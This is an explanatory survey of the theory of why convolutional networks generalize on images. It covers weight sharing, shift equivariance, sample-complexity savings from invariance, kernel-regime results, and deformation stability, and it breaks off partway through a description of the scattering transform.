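# Why convolutional networks generalize on images: what the theory of their inductive bias establishes

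## What convolutional networks build in, and what a theory must explain

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network, used mostly on images, with many stacked layers that each apply one set of small filters at every position of their input. Engineers first used CNNs in the late 1980s to read handwritten characters. CNNs became the standard tool of computer vision after one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Newer vision transformers now match them when trained on very large image collections, but convolutional layers remain common, especially in systems that clean up or generate images.

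CNNs learn to recognize images from far fewer examples than networks without convolutional structure. The intuitive explanation is that nearby pixels are related and a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Turning this into theorems has been harder, because a theorem has to establish how much building in each property reduces the number of examples needed, for what kind of data, and whether the usual training method can achieve that reduction.

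### Filters, channels, pooling and receptive fields

Many of the proofs replace the image with a ring of pixels. Favero's doctoral thesis on locality and compositionality in deep learning, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), takes an input of d pixels x_1, …, x_d and sets x_{i+d} = x_i, which makes the last pixel a neighbor of the first. Because a ring has no edges, all positions are equivalent.

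A filter of size s is a list of s weights, w_1 to w_s. Convolution slides the filter around the ring and computes, at each position i,

z_i = σ(w_1 x_i + w_2 x_{i+1} + … + w_s x_{i+s−1} + b),

where b is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually max(0, u). The s pixels that enter z_i form a patch. The values z_1 to z_d form a new ring, which amounts to a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer normally has many filters and so produces many maps, called channels, and each filter in the next layer reads a patch of all these channels at once.

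Two further operations shrink the maps. A filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time. Pooling replaces a group of neighboring values with their average or maximum. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, vary the width of the pooling window. A width of 1 leaves the map unchanged, while a width of d, which covers the whole input (global pooling), reduces each channel to a single number that no longer depends on where the pattern was.

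The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can influence it. In the first layer this is one patch. The field grows with depth, at a rate that depends on the stride. With filters of size 2 and a stride of 1, L layers give a receptive field of L + 1 pixels. With a stride of 2 in every layer, the field doubles with each layer, so L layers give 2^L pixels. To cover a line of 1,024 pixels, a network therefore needs 1,023 layers with a stride of 1 and 10 layers with a stride of 2.

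### Three ways to wire one layer

The natural comparison for a CNN is a fully connected network (FCN), in which every unit takes the whole input and has its own weights. A locally connected network (LCN) is between the two. Each of its units takes one small patch of the input but still has its own weights, so the filter in the top left corner may differ from the one in the bottom right. A CNN is an LCN that uses the same weights at every position.

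The difference in size is large. Take a layer that turns one 32 by 32 single-channel map into another, with 3 by 3 filters for the two local networks. Ignoring the constants b and letting the filters wrap around at the edges, the count is:

| Network | Pixels each unit reads | Filters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 1,024 | one per unit | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
| LCN | 9 | one per unit | 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 |
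| CNN | 9 | one for all units | 9 |

Locality (each output depends only on a small neighborhood) reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and weight sharing reduces it by another factor of 1,024. Adding channels multiplies all three counts by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratios. Weight sharing also makes the layer equivariant, meaning that when the input shifts, the map shifts with it.

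Every convolutional network (CNN) is a locally connected network (LCN) that uses the same filters at every position, and every LCN is a fully connected network (FCN) in which most of the weights are zero. An FCN with as many units can therefore compute anything a CNN can, so the CNN's advantage must come from what its architecture excludes. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes constructing a CNN from an FCN by removing weights and forcing the remaining ones to be equal across positions.

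Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish biases that restrict the available functions from biases that only rank them. Convolution restricts the functions, and the training method can then rank those that remain. For example, linear regression with more unknowns than data points has infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly, and the model itself doesn't favor any of them. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*.

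### How many examples an unbiased learner needs

The generalization error of a trained network is its expected error on new examples from the same source as the training set. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reduce that error to a given level, and it is the measure of an inductive bias's value in most of the theory.

Suppose a learner can assume only that the target function is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance δ changes the correct output by at most δ. A reasonable guess for a new image is then the label of the nearest training image, and the error is at most the distance between the two. In d dimensions, n scattered points lie roughly n^(−1/d) apart, so the error falls as n^(−1/d), and halving it takes 2^d times as much data. For a 32 by 32 grayscale image, d is 1,024, and 2^1,024 has 309 digits. This exponential growth of the sample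 complexity, the number of examples needed, with the number of input dimensions is called the curse of dimensionality.

A better learning method does not remove the curse of dimensionality. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) shows why with a function that has one small bump in each of the 2^d quadrants of the input space, each pointing up or down independently of the others. The function is Lipschitz, but a learner with no example from a given quadrant can only guess the direction of the bump there. Assuming ordinary smoothness helps little. If the target has m well-behaved derivatives, the error falls as n^(−m/d). Favero points out that this rate avoids the curse only if m grows in proportion to d, and a function that labels photographs is unlikely to be that smooth.

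Measured learning curves are very different from this. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, fitted the form n^(−β) to the error and found β of about 0.4 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Halving the error therefore takes about 6 times as much data on MNIST and about 1,000 times as much on CIFAR-10. For the best networks on ImageNet, Favero cites exponents between 0.3 and 0.5, which means that halving the error takes 4 to 10 times as much data.

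Spigler and colleagues obtained their numbers with learners that contained no convolution, so the images themselves must be part of the reason these learners avoid the curse of dimensionality. Spigler and colleagues credit the small effective dimension of the data: real images fill only a thin subset of the space of all pixel arrays. Favero accepts this but doubts that it is enough, because estimates of the effective dimension of visual data still run into the tens or hundreds, and generic methods that can exploit low dimension often do much worse than deep networks. Some other property of images seems to matter too, and it must be one that the architecture of a CNN can use.

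### Why counting weights is not an explanation

Having fewer weights leaves a CNN less room to overfit, but it can still fit random labels, so the weight count alone doesn't explain why it generalizes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 images in ten classes, replaced the training labels with random ones, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of Inception, a CNN with 1,649,402 weights, fitted the random labels with 100% accuracy but scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

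Weight sharing reduces the number of parameters, but practical CNNs have so many channels that they are still large enough to memorize a training set. This makes the classical guarantees uninformative. Those guarantees bound the gap between training and test error using the richness of the set of functions a network can express. One standard measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is essentially the ability to fit random labels. If a network can fit them perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum, and the resulting bound on the test error is trivial.

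The same experiments included an FCN with 1,735,178 weights. It also fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly, but after training on the true labels it classified 52.39% of the test images correctly. Inception, which was nearly the same size, scored 33 percentage points higher. The two networks differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled test of convolution. For example, Inception used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity, and its test accuracy fell to 82.00% without it. Still, the number of weights cannot explain a gap of that size.

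A small number of weights does not guarantee anything in general either. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single adjustable number, α. With a suitable choice of α, these curves can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so the family has infinite capacity by the classical measure, the VC dimension.

Researchers still dispute what the random-label experiment means for learning theory. Wilson argues that it never required new foundations. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well, and older bounds cover such cases. In one, the user assigns every function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. With n training examples, the gap between training and test error is then at most of the order of √(log(1/P(h))/n). This bound can be small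 even for a very large network if training ends at a function with a high prior weight, for instance one that compresses into a small file.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling an individual function "simple" depends on the language used to describe it, and that explanations based on such simplicity rely on an unstated assumption about the world. The bound that Wilson uses is proven for any prior, but whether it is small for photographs depends on whether the prior favors the functions that label them. Explaining why CNNs generalize on images therefore requires identifying a property of images and showing that the architecture favors functions suited to it.

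### Kernel regression and the kernel regime

Several of the sharpest results about CNNs concern a simpler learner, kernel regression. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs,

f(x) = a_1 K(x_1, x) + … + a_n K(x_n, x),

and training consists of choosing the coefficients a_1 to a_n to fit the labels, usually with a penalty (the ridge) that keeps f from varying too wildly. The inductive bias is out in the open here. Every kernel comes with a ranked list of basic patterns, its eigenfunctions, and n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n of them. A kernel suits a task when the target function consists mostly of patterns near the top of the list.

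Neural networks enter through a limit. Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and θ_0 for their random starting values. In a very wide network, under a standard scaling of the weights, each weight barely moves during training, although the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then stays close to its linear approximation,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + (θ − θ_0) · ∇f(x; θ_0),

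and training it by gradient descent is equivalent to kernel regression. The kernel is the product of the gradients at the two inputs, ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x′; θ_0), which researchers call the neural tangent kernel. This very wide limit is the kernel regime, also known as the lazy regime.

The gradient depends on the architecture, so the measure of similarity does too. Favero derives the kernels for networks with one hidden layer. The kernel of a fully connected network compares two whole images. The kernel of a locally connected network compares patches at the same position in the two images and averages the results over positions. With weight sharing and global average pooling, the kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, so two photographs count as similar if they contain similar parts, even in different places.

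The kernel picture gains this clarity by keeping the network's features, the patterns to which its hidden units respond, as the random starting weights set them. For this reason, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) warn in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, it often overstates the number of examples a real network needs. Misiakiewicz and Mei report that on CIFAR-10, kernels derived from convolutional architectures reached about 87% to 90% accuracy, against 99% for the best CNNs at the time. Convolutional wiring evidently accounts for much of a CNN's accuracy without any feature learning, but not all of it.

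### Representation, samples and training

Surveys from *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) divide the theory into three parts. Approximation concerns which functions the network can represent, generalization concerns how many samples it needs to pick out the right one, and optimization concerns which function gradient descent finds. A theorem about one part may imply nothing about the others, and readers can easily think it proves more than it does.

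Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, give an example of a function that some CNNs cannot represent. The target is the product of the first and last pixels on a line of N pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. A CNN with filters of size 2, no downsampling and fewer than N − 1 layers has no unit whose receptive field contains both pixels. Its output is therefore a sum of functions that are each independent of at least one of the two pixels, and no such sum equals their product. Wang and Wu prove that the worst-case error is at least 1/8 for any choice of weights, so more data cannot bring it below that.

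An FCN can express everything a CNN can, so the difference between them must appear in the number of samples they need or in the outcome of training. Even if a network has weights that solve a task, and the training set contains enough information to identify them, gradient descent may fail to reach them in a reasonable time. Favero notes that this can happen with hierarchical tasks, in which large features consist of smaller ones. In the kernel regime this difficulty disappears, because fitting the coefficients is a convex problem that gradient descent reliably solves. Outside that regime, a bound on the number of samples can hold for an idealized learner that searches all possible weights but may not apply to the network that gradient descent produces.

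## Translation symmetry and how many samples it saves

A network that shares its weights across positions can recognize cats in parts of the picture where it saw none during training. Several theorems show that, at least for simplified learners, this reduces the number of examples needed by a factor roughly equal to the number of possible shifts. That reduction is large enough to matter in practice but far too small to remove the curse of dimensionality.

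### Equivariance and invariance

A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, the cyclic shifts of a ring of d pixels form a group with d elements, from no shift to a shift by d − 1 places. Two shifts in a row amount to a single shift, and each shift has one that undoes it. An image of 32 by 32 pixels that wraps around at its edges has 1,024 shifts, one for each combination of a horizontal and a vertical move. Each element g of the group turns an image x into an image written g·x. The orbit of x is the set of all such images g·x.

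A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g and every input x. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. An image classifier should be invariant to shifts, because shifting an image doesn't change its label. A network that removes noise from photographs should be equivariant to shifts, because shifting the noisy photograph should shift the cleaned one by the same amount.

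### Why equivariance leads to convolution

Convolutions are the only shift-equivariant linear maps, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let T be the shift by one place, (Tx)_i = x_{i+1}. Any linear map from the ring to itself has the form

y_i = A_{i,1} x_1 + A_{i,2} x_2 + … + A_{i,d} x_d,

with d² weights that can take any values. The map is equivariant if shifting and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then shifting. It is enough to check this for T, since every other shift repeats T. If the shift comes first, the weight on x_{j+1} in output i is A_{i,j}. If the map comes first, output i of the shifted result is the old output i + 1, where the weight on x_{j+1} is A_{i+1,j+1}. The two results agree for every image exactly when

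A_{i+1,j+1} = A_{i,j} for all i and j,

with indices that wrap around. The weights are then constant along each diagonal of the matrix and depend only on the difference j − i. Such a matrix is known as circulant. Writing w_k for the weight at difference k − 1 gives

y_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 x_{i+1} + … + w_d x_{i+d−1},

which is a convolution with a filter as wide as the ring.

For a layer that maps one 32 by 32 image to another, translation equivariance reduces the number of weights from 1,048,576 to 1,024 by requiring the layer to share weights across positions. Reducing the number further, to the 9 weights of a 3 by 3 filter, requires the separate assumption of locality.

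The same reasoning works for other transformations. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced networks built on group convolution, in which a signal assigns a number to every element of a group and a layer computes

y(g) = Σ_h w(g⁻¹h) x(h).

For cyclic shifts, g⁻¹h is the difference j − i. For any compact group, including every finite group, group convolutions are the most general linear equivariant maps between such signals. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, cite Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi (2018), among others, for this theorem.

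### From equivariant layers to an invariant classifier

A nonlinearity such as max(0, u) acts on each value of a map separately, so shifting the map before or after applying it gives the same result. Two equivariant steps in a row are also equivariant, so a stack of convolutions and nonlinearities is equivariant at any depth.

Global pooling turns equivariance into invariance, because a shift only reorders the values in a map, and neither their average nor their maximum depends on the order. Many older CNNs instead feed the last map into a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position, so the classifier as a whole is not invariant even though its convolutional layers are equivariant.

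### Where real networks lose the symmetry

A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second value. If the input moves by two pixels, the output moves by one, but no shift of the output matches a one-pixel move of the input. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) point out in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* that a network with such a layer is invariant only to shifts by multiples of two pixels. Each additional layer with a stride of 2 doubles the required shift, so after five such layers, exact equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one in every 1,024 shifts.

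This matters more when the map varies quickly. If a map's values alternate between 1 and 0, keeping every second value produces either all ones or all zeros, depending on where the count starts, so a one-pixel shift changes the pooled average from 1 to 0. This effect is called aliasing, and it occurs when a pattern too fine for the coarser grid reappears as a different pattern. Aliasing is milder in smooth maps because their neighboring values are similar, so blurring a map before shrinking it helps.

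The edges of the image cause a different problem. Behboodi and Cesa describe conventional CNNs as only approximately equivariant because photographs do not wrap around. Most networks surround each feature map with zeros so that it keeps its size. With this padding, a filter that adds up three adjacent pixels, applied to a line of pixels that all equal 1, outputs 3 in the interior and 2 at both ends. Each further layer with filters of this size can carry the difference one pixel inward, until even units well inside the image respond differently depending on their distance from the edge. A CNN with zero padding can therefore learn to use absolute position, which also matters in diffusion models.

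The theorems on sample complexity leave these complications out. They mostly treat shifts that wrap around and learners that are exactly invariant.

### What averaging over shifts removes

Any predictor f can be made invariant by averaging its output over the orbit of the input:

f̄(x) = (1/d) Σ_g f(g·x).

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) use this operation in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* to calculate exactly how much invariance improves generalization. They write f as f̄ plus a remainder, f⊥ = f − f̄, which averages to zero over every orbit. They also assume that the input distribution is invariant, so that an image and its shifted copies are equally likely. Since f̄ is constant on each orbit, the product of f̄ and f⊥ then averages to zero too. The two functions are therefore orthogonal, and averaging is an orthogonal projection.

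Now suppose that the true function f* is invariant. The difference f* − f̄ is invariant too, and hence at right angles to f⊥. Pythagoras's theorem gives

E(f* − f)² = E(f* − f̄)² + E(f⊥)².

Replacing f with f̄ lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of f⊥, so the error falls unless f was already invariant. A modified average gives the same result for equivariant functions.

For linear regression Elesedy and Zaidi work out the size of the gain. With independent Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance σ² and n > d + 1 examples, averaging the least-squares solution lowers its expected error by

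σ² a/(n − d − 1),

where a is the number of independent linear functions that average to zero. A shift-invariant linear function must give every pixel the same weight, so only one of the d dimensions survives averaging and a = d − 1. Since the error of ordinary least squares is σ² d/(n − d − 1), invariance removes all but 1/d of it. Equivariant maps from the ring to itself lead to the same fraction: of d² dimensions, the d circulant ones survive.

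The linear regression example is limited because the only shift-invariant linear functions of an image are multiples of its total brightness, which is little help in recognizing objects. Useful invariant functions are nonlinear, and the kernel results cover those.

### A saving the size of the group

Averaging a kernel over shifts makes it shift-invariant. The average replaces K(x, x′) with the mean of K(g·x, x′) over all shifts g. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) compares the ordinary and invariant kernels on inputs drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere or from all strings of d values ±1. The ordinary kernel learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ once the number of examples n is well above d^ℓ, which is about the number of linearly independent polynomials of that degree. There are only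 about 1/d as many linearly independent shift-invariant ones, so d^(ℓ−1) examples are enough for the invariant kernel.

For example, to learn the target x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + … + x_dx_1, a learner that ignores the symmetry has to search among all products of two pixels. With d = 1,024, it needs on the order of a million examples, while the invariant kernel needs on the order of a thousand, leaving out constants. Mei and colleagues tested the prediction with d = 30 on invariant polynomials of degree one, two and three, and the error dropped at about the predicted sample sizes for both kernels.

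They also tested the invariant kernel on MNIST digits, each moved by a random cyclic shift. It reached the same error with far fewer examples. They then kept only the strongest frequencies in each image and varied how many. The saving grew with the number of frequencies at first and then leveled off. This fits their explanation that the relevant d is the number of directions in which the images vary appreciably, not the number of pixels. The saving on natural images is therefore likely to be smaller than the pixel count suggests.

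Mei and colleagues let the dimension d grow with the number of examples n. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, instead fix d and let n grow, and they allow any group of pixel permutations. The invariant kernel then behaves as if it had more examples, by a factor that approaches the size of the group. For cyclic shifts, this factor approaches d quickly. Larger groups can eventually save more, but the full saving may require more examples. For instance, cutting the ring into r blocks of s pixels and shifting each block independently gives a group of s^r elements, but with small blocks the full saving appears only at much larger n.

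Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the result from spheres to general compact curved spaces and to continuous groups. For a target with m square-integrable derivatives, the squared error of the invariant kernel falls as

(σ² V/n)^(2m/(2m+d)),

where V is the volume of the space of orbits. A finite group divides V by its size, which has the same effect as multiplying n by that size. For targets as smooth as the kernel assumes, they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Networks that learn features are harder to analyze, but Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, derive an exact counterpart for one such model, in which weight sharing speeds up training by a factor equal to the number of positions.

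Another way to use the symmetry is data augmentation, which here means adding every shifted copy of each training image to the training set. Mei and colleagues cite a 2019 result that, for kernel regression, this gives exactly the same predictor as the invariant kernel but requires d times as many training points. One can also train an ordinary kernel and average its predictions over shifts afterwards, but Mei and colleagues prove that this gains almost nothing in their setting.

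This is compatible with Elesedy and Zaidi's formula, which guarantees an improvement equal to the mean square of f⊥, because that quantity is tiny here. When n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the ordinary kernel learns the target's component of degree ℓ or lower and little else. This component is already invariant, so averaging has almost nothing to remove. The remaining error comes from the higher-degree components that the predictor lacks, and averaging cannot add them.

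### Why the curse of dimensionality remains

Whether a factor of d is a lot depends on how fast the error falls with n. For a quadratic target it replaces a million examples with a thousand. For a target that is only Lipschitz, the error falls as n^(−1/d), and the same factor is worth almost nothing. With d = 1,024 and 1,024 shifts, the error changes by a factor of

1,024^(−1/1,024) ≈ 0.993.

The symmetry lowers the error by about 0.7%. Halving the error would take 2^1,024 times as much data, and the 1,024 shifts are equivalent to only 2^10 times as much. Bietti and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own setting. For Lipschitz targets, the exponent of their rate is of order 1/d with or without invariance, and they show that this exponent cannot be improved under their assumptions.

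Treating shifts as continuous barely helps. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem, a continuous group does improve the exponent, because it lowers the dimension d by up to the dimension of the group. But shifts of a flat image have only two dimensions, horizontal and vertical, so they reduce 1,024 dimensions to 1,022 at best.

A more promising idea is to use many more transformations than rigid shifts. Bietti and colleagues consider targets that are smooth over a set of small deformations, which need not form a group. Each deformation permutes the pixels and changes the displacement between any two of them by at most a fixed multiple of their distance. The smallest set that goes beyond rigid shifts contains at least 1.714^d permutations, and Bietti and colleagues prove that the saving in samples grows exponentially with d. They add that these permutations resemble local shuffling of pixels more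 than the smooth stretching of a real image.

Even exponential savings in samples have a limited effect when learning suffers from the curse of dimensionality. If the error falls as n^(−1/d), multiplying n by 1.714^d divides the error by 1.714. This improvement is a constant factor, and the error still falls just as slowly as more samples are added. Bietti and colleagues conclude that efficient learning needs other structure, and name local connectivity, hierarchy and feature learning as candidates.

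### Symmetry does not make training easy

The kernel results concern how many examples are needed and assume that fitting them is easy, which is true for kernels. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, ask whether symmetry also helps gradient descent find the right function. They use a standard model of learning in which the learner submits a function of the input and the label and receives that function's average over the data, to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. Gradient descent on the squared error fits this model because the labels enter the gradient only through the average of the label times the gradient of the network's output.

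Their simplest result concerns yes-or-no functions of d bits that are invariant under a group G. A learner that has to cope with every such function needs at least

2^(d−1) τ²/|G|

queries. For cyclic shifts and a fixed tolerance this is of order 2^d/d. With d = 1,024, the symmetry reduces 2^1,024 to 2^1,014. Much larger groups can make the problem easy. If the function is invariant under all permutations of the bits, it depends only on how many of them are 1, and the corresponding bound is of order √d.

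Learning arbitrary shift-invariant functions may be unnecessary, so Kiani and colleagues also study functions that small symmetric networks can compute on Gaussian inputs, including CNNs with one hidden layer. For learners that use only correlations with the label, as gradient descent on the squared error does, the lower bounds for these classes still grow faster than any polynomial in the relevant input dimension.

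These worst-case results show that each class contains some functions that are hard to learn, but not that the functions that label photographs are among them. Kiani and colleagues mention earlier algorithms that learn restricted classes of CNNs efficiently, and take their own bounds as evidence that a guarantee for gradient descent requires structure beyond symmetry.

### Images that are only approximately symmetric

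Real images are not translation invariant. Photographers center their subjects, the sky is usually at the top, and an object that moves far enough leaves the frame. Both the target function and the distribution of images may therefore violate the assumptions behind these results.

The effect of a slightly non-invariant target follows from the argument of Elesedy and Zaidi. If f* has a non-invariant part f*⊥ of its own, averaging the predictor removes the error in estimating that part but adds the mean square of f*⊥. For linear regression with n > d + 1, averaging still pays as long as

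σ² (d − 1)/(n − d − 1) > E(f*⊥)².

Only the left side shrinks as n grows, so imposing an approximate symmetry helps when data are scarce but hurts when they are plentiful. With d = 1,024, noise of variance 1 and a non-invariant part of mean square 0.01, the change comes at about 103,000 examples.

The memorization experiments of Dirksen and colleagues illustrate another way a non-invariant distribution of images can eliminate the saving. The researchers bound the size that a shift-invariant CNN needs to fit a given two-class data set perfectly. Their bound depends on the number of clusters needed to cover one of the classes, where each cluster contains images that are similar up to a shift and is separated from the other class. The network they construct has a first layer of random filters, a second layer with at most one filter per cluster, and global max pooling.

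If a data set contains all shifted copies of every image, a fully connected network (FCN) has to cover each copy separately. Dirksen and colleagues tested this by adding copies of each image at four horizontal positions. The FCN then needed 3.98 times as many second-layer units as the CNN needed filters on MNIST, and 3.92 times as many on CIFAR-10, both close to 4, the number of positions. On the original images, the CNN needed more weights in total than the FCN on both data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it also needed slightly more filters than the FCN needed units. Dirksen and colleagues suspect this is because the original images are centered, so the data contain few shifted copies. Part of the difference in weights comes from their construction, in which the second-layer filters span the whole image. These counts measure only what each network needs to fit the training set, and only the CNN is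 guaranteed to classify unseen shifts of the training images correctly.

Experiments with trained networks show a similar dependence on the amount of data, but for rotations instead of shifts. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) modified ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, to be equivariant to quarter-turns as well. They chose quarter-turns because these map the pixel grid exactly onto itself. The modified network stores each feature in four orientations and shares weights among them, which reduces the number of weights from 50.3 million to 8.4 million. They trained both networks three times on each of nine data sets, which had about 3,300 to 262,000 training images. They also trained the standard network on randomly rotated images, and compared the two architectures after pre-training on ImageNet. The table gives validation accuracy in percent for four of the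 data sets and the average over all nine.

| Data set | Standard | Standard, rotated training images | Equivariant | Standard, pre-trained | Equivariant, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 56.13 | 47.03 | 71.35 | 95.68 | 94.32 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 29.13 | 16.03 | 57.00 | 86.30 | 82.20 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.79 | 25.05 | 38.53 | 66.99 | 62.80 |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 83.18 | 82.47 | 85.02 | 90.37 | 90.01 |
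| Average of all nine | 57.26 | 49.55 | 67.52 | 84.47 | 81.63 |

Without pre-training, the equivariant network was better on every data set, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. The advantage shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. This estimate is rough because the line is fitted to only nine data points and the estimate lies just beyond the largest data set in the study. After pre-training on ImageNet, the standard network was ahead by 2.84 points. One would expect this pattern from an assumption that saves data but is not exactly right.

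Rotational symmetry may not account for the whole advantage, because the equivariant network is also smaller. A network with 50 million weights can easily overfit a few thousand images, and the equivariant one has a sixth as many. Hölzl and colleagues argue against size as the explanation by comparing two versions of their network with equal numbers of weights. One passes the orientation of its features to the final classifier, and the other discards it to make the output invariant. The first scored 4.97 points higher. This shows that orientation is useful, but both versions may also have benefited from being smaller than the standard network. When they repeated the comparison between equivariant and standard networks with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain fell from 11.84 to 4.80 points, which is consistent with size being part of the explanation.

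The results for rotated training images are a reason for caution in applying the kernel theory to trained networks. Augmentation and built-in invariance are equivalent in kernel regression, but with these images augmentation lowered the standard network's average accuracy by 7.71 points, while the network with built-in invariance beat the standard network by about 5 points.

The benefit also did not depend on how symmetric the images were. Hölzl and colleagues measured symmetry by training a classifier to tell original images from rotated ones. On the tissue slides it did no better than chance, at 50.2%, so these images have no preferred orientation, and equivariance gained less than 2 points. On the aircraft photographs, which are almost never upside down, the classifier was right 87.6% of the time, and equivariance gained nearly 28 points. If the benefit came from the symmetry of whole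 images, we would expect the opposite. The useful symmetry may be in the parts of the images. An edge or a corner can occur at any angle even when the airplane is upright, and an equivariant layer has to learn it only once.

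## Stability to small deformations

Images of the same thing vary mostly in ways that a shift can't reproduce. Two handwritten 3s, for example, differ in slant and in the size of their loops. An influential explanation of why CNNs work is that their outputs change little under small deformations like these. Theorems support this explanation for some convolutional architectures, and experiments suggest that successful networks acquire this stability during training.

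### Deformations and the stability condition

It is easier here to treat an image as a function x(u) that gives the brightness at each point u of the plane. A deformation displaces the content of the image by an amount τ(u) that can vary from point to point:

x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)).

If τ is the same everywhere, the deformation is a translation. Otherwise the image also stretches or bends, and the gradient ∇τ measures by how much. For example, τ(u) = 0.01u enlarges the image by about 1%. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, some of the content moves by 10 pixels, but the gradient is only 0.01. As long as the gradient stays below 1 in size, the image cannot fold over itself, so the deformation is invertible.

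Let Φ(x) be a representation of the image, such as the values in one layer of a network. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, introduced the idea of bounding the change in Φ by the size of the deformation. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, write the condition as

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C_1 max|∇τ| + C_2 max|τ|) ‖x‖,

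where C_1 and C_2 must work for every image and every small deformation. The first term allows for stretching and bending, and the second for the net shift. If Φ is to be exactly translation invariant, C_2 has to be zero.

Stability to small deformations is deliberately a weaker requirement than invariance to all deformations. Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that deforming a 1 can turn it into a 7, so a representation that ignored all deformations would confuse the two digits.

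### Why translation invariance is not enough

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Shifting the image changes only the phases, so the list of amplitudes, called the Fourier modulus, is exactly translation invariant.

The Fourier modulus is not stable to deformations. If an image is a wave with 100 cycles across it, enlarging it by 1% leaves 99 cycles in the frame. All the amplitude in entry 100 of the Fourier modulus moves to entry 99, so the distance between the moduli before and after is √2 ‖x‖, the same as between two unrelated waves of that strength. Since the deformation's gradient is 0.01, C_1 would have to be at least 141. A wave with 1,000 cycles and an enlargement of 0.1% would require at least 1,414. The required value grows without limit as the frequency increases, so no constant works for all images.

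Another way to obtain invariance is to shift every image until some landmark, such as the strongest response of a chosen filter, is at a fixed position. Bruna and Mallat show that this is unstable to small deformations, as the Fourier modulus is, because the distance between two images aligned in this way is at least 1/(2π) times the distance between their Fourier moduli. Heavy blurring gives stability, but it destroys the fine detail that distinguishes many images.

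### How the scattering transform works

Mallat's scattering transform is a convolutional network with fixed filters that is stable and still keeps information about fine detail. It has four steps.

1. **Filter with wavelets.** A wavelet is a short wave under a smooth envelope. The transform uses copies of one wavelet at different orientations and at scales that differ by factors of 2. Each copy responds to a band of frequencies, and the width of the band is proportional to its central frequency. A filter centered on 100 cycles might cover 70 to 140, so moving a component from 100 to 99 hardly changes its response. At 1,000 cycles the same enlargement moves the component ten times as far, but the band is ten times as wide.

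2. **Take the modulus.** The filtered image still shifts when the input shifts, and simply averaging it gives zero because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel. The wavelets are complex-valued, with two parts a quarter of a cycle apart, and the modulus is the square root of the sum of their squares. It removes the rapid oscillation and leaves a slowly varying map of how strongly the pattern is present. Because it acts on each point separately, deforming the map before or after this step gives the same result.

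3. **Average over a window.** Averaging the map over windows of width 2^J makes it nearly invariant to shifts much smaller than 2^J.

4. **Filter the map again.** Averaging discards the variation within each window. To recover some of it, the transform applies wavelets to the map from step 2 and repeats the modulus and the averaging. Suppose that the image contains waves of 100 and 110 cycles. The modulus then rises and falls 10 times across the image, and a wavelet tuned to 10 cycles detects this.

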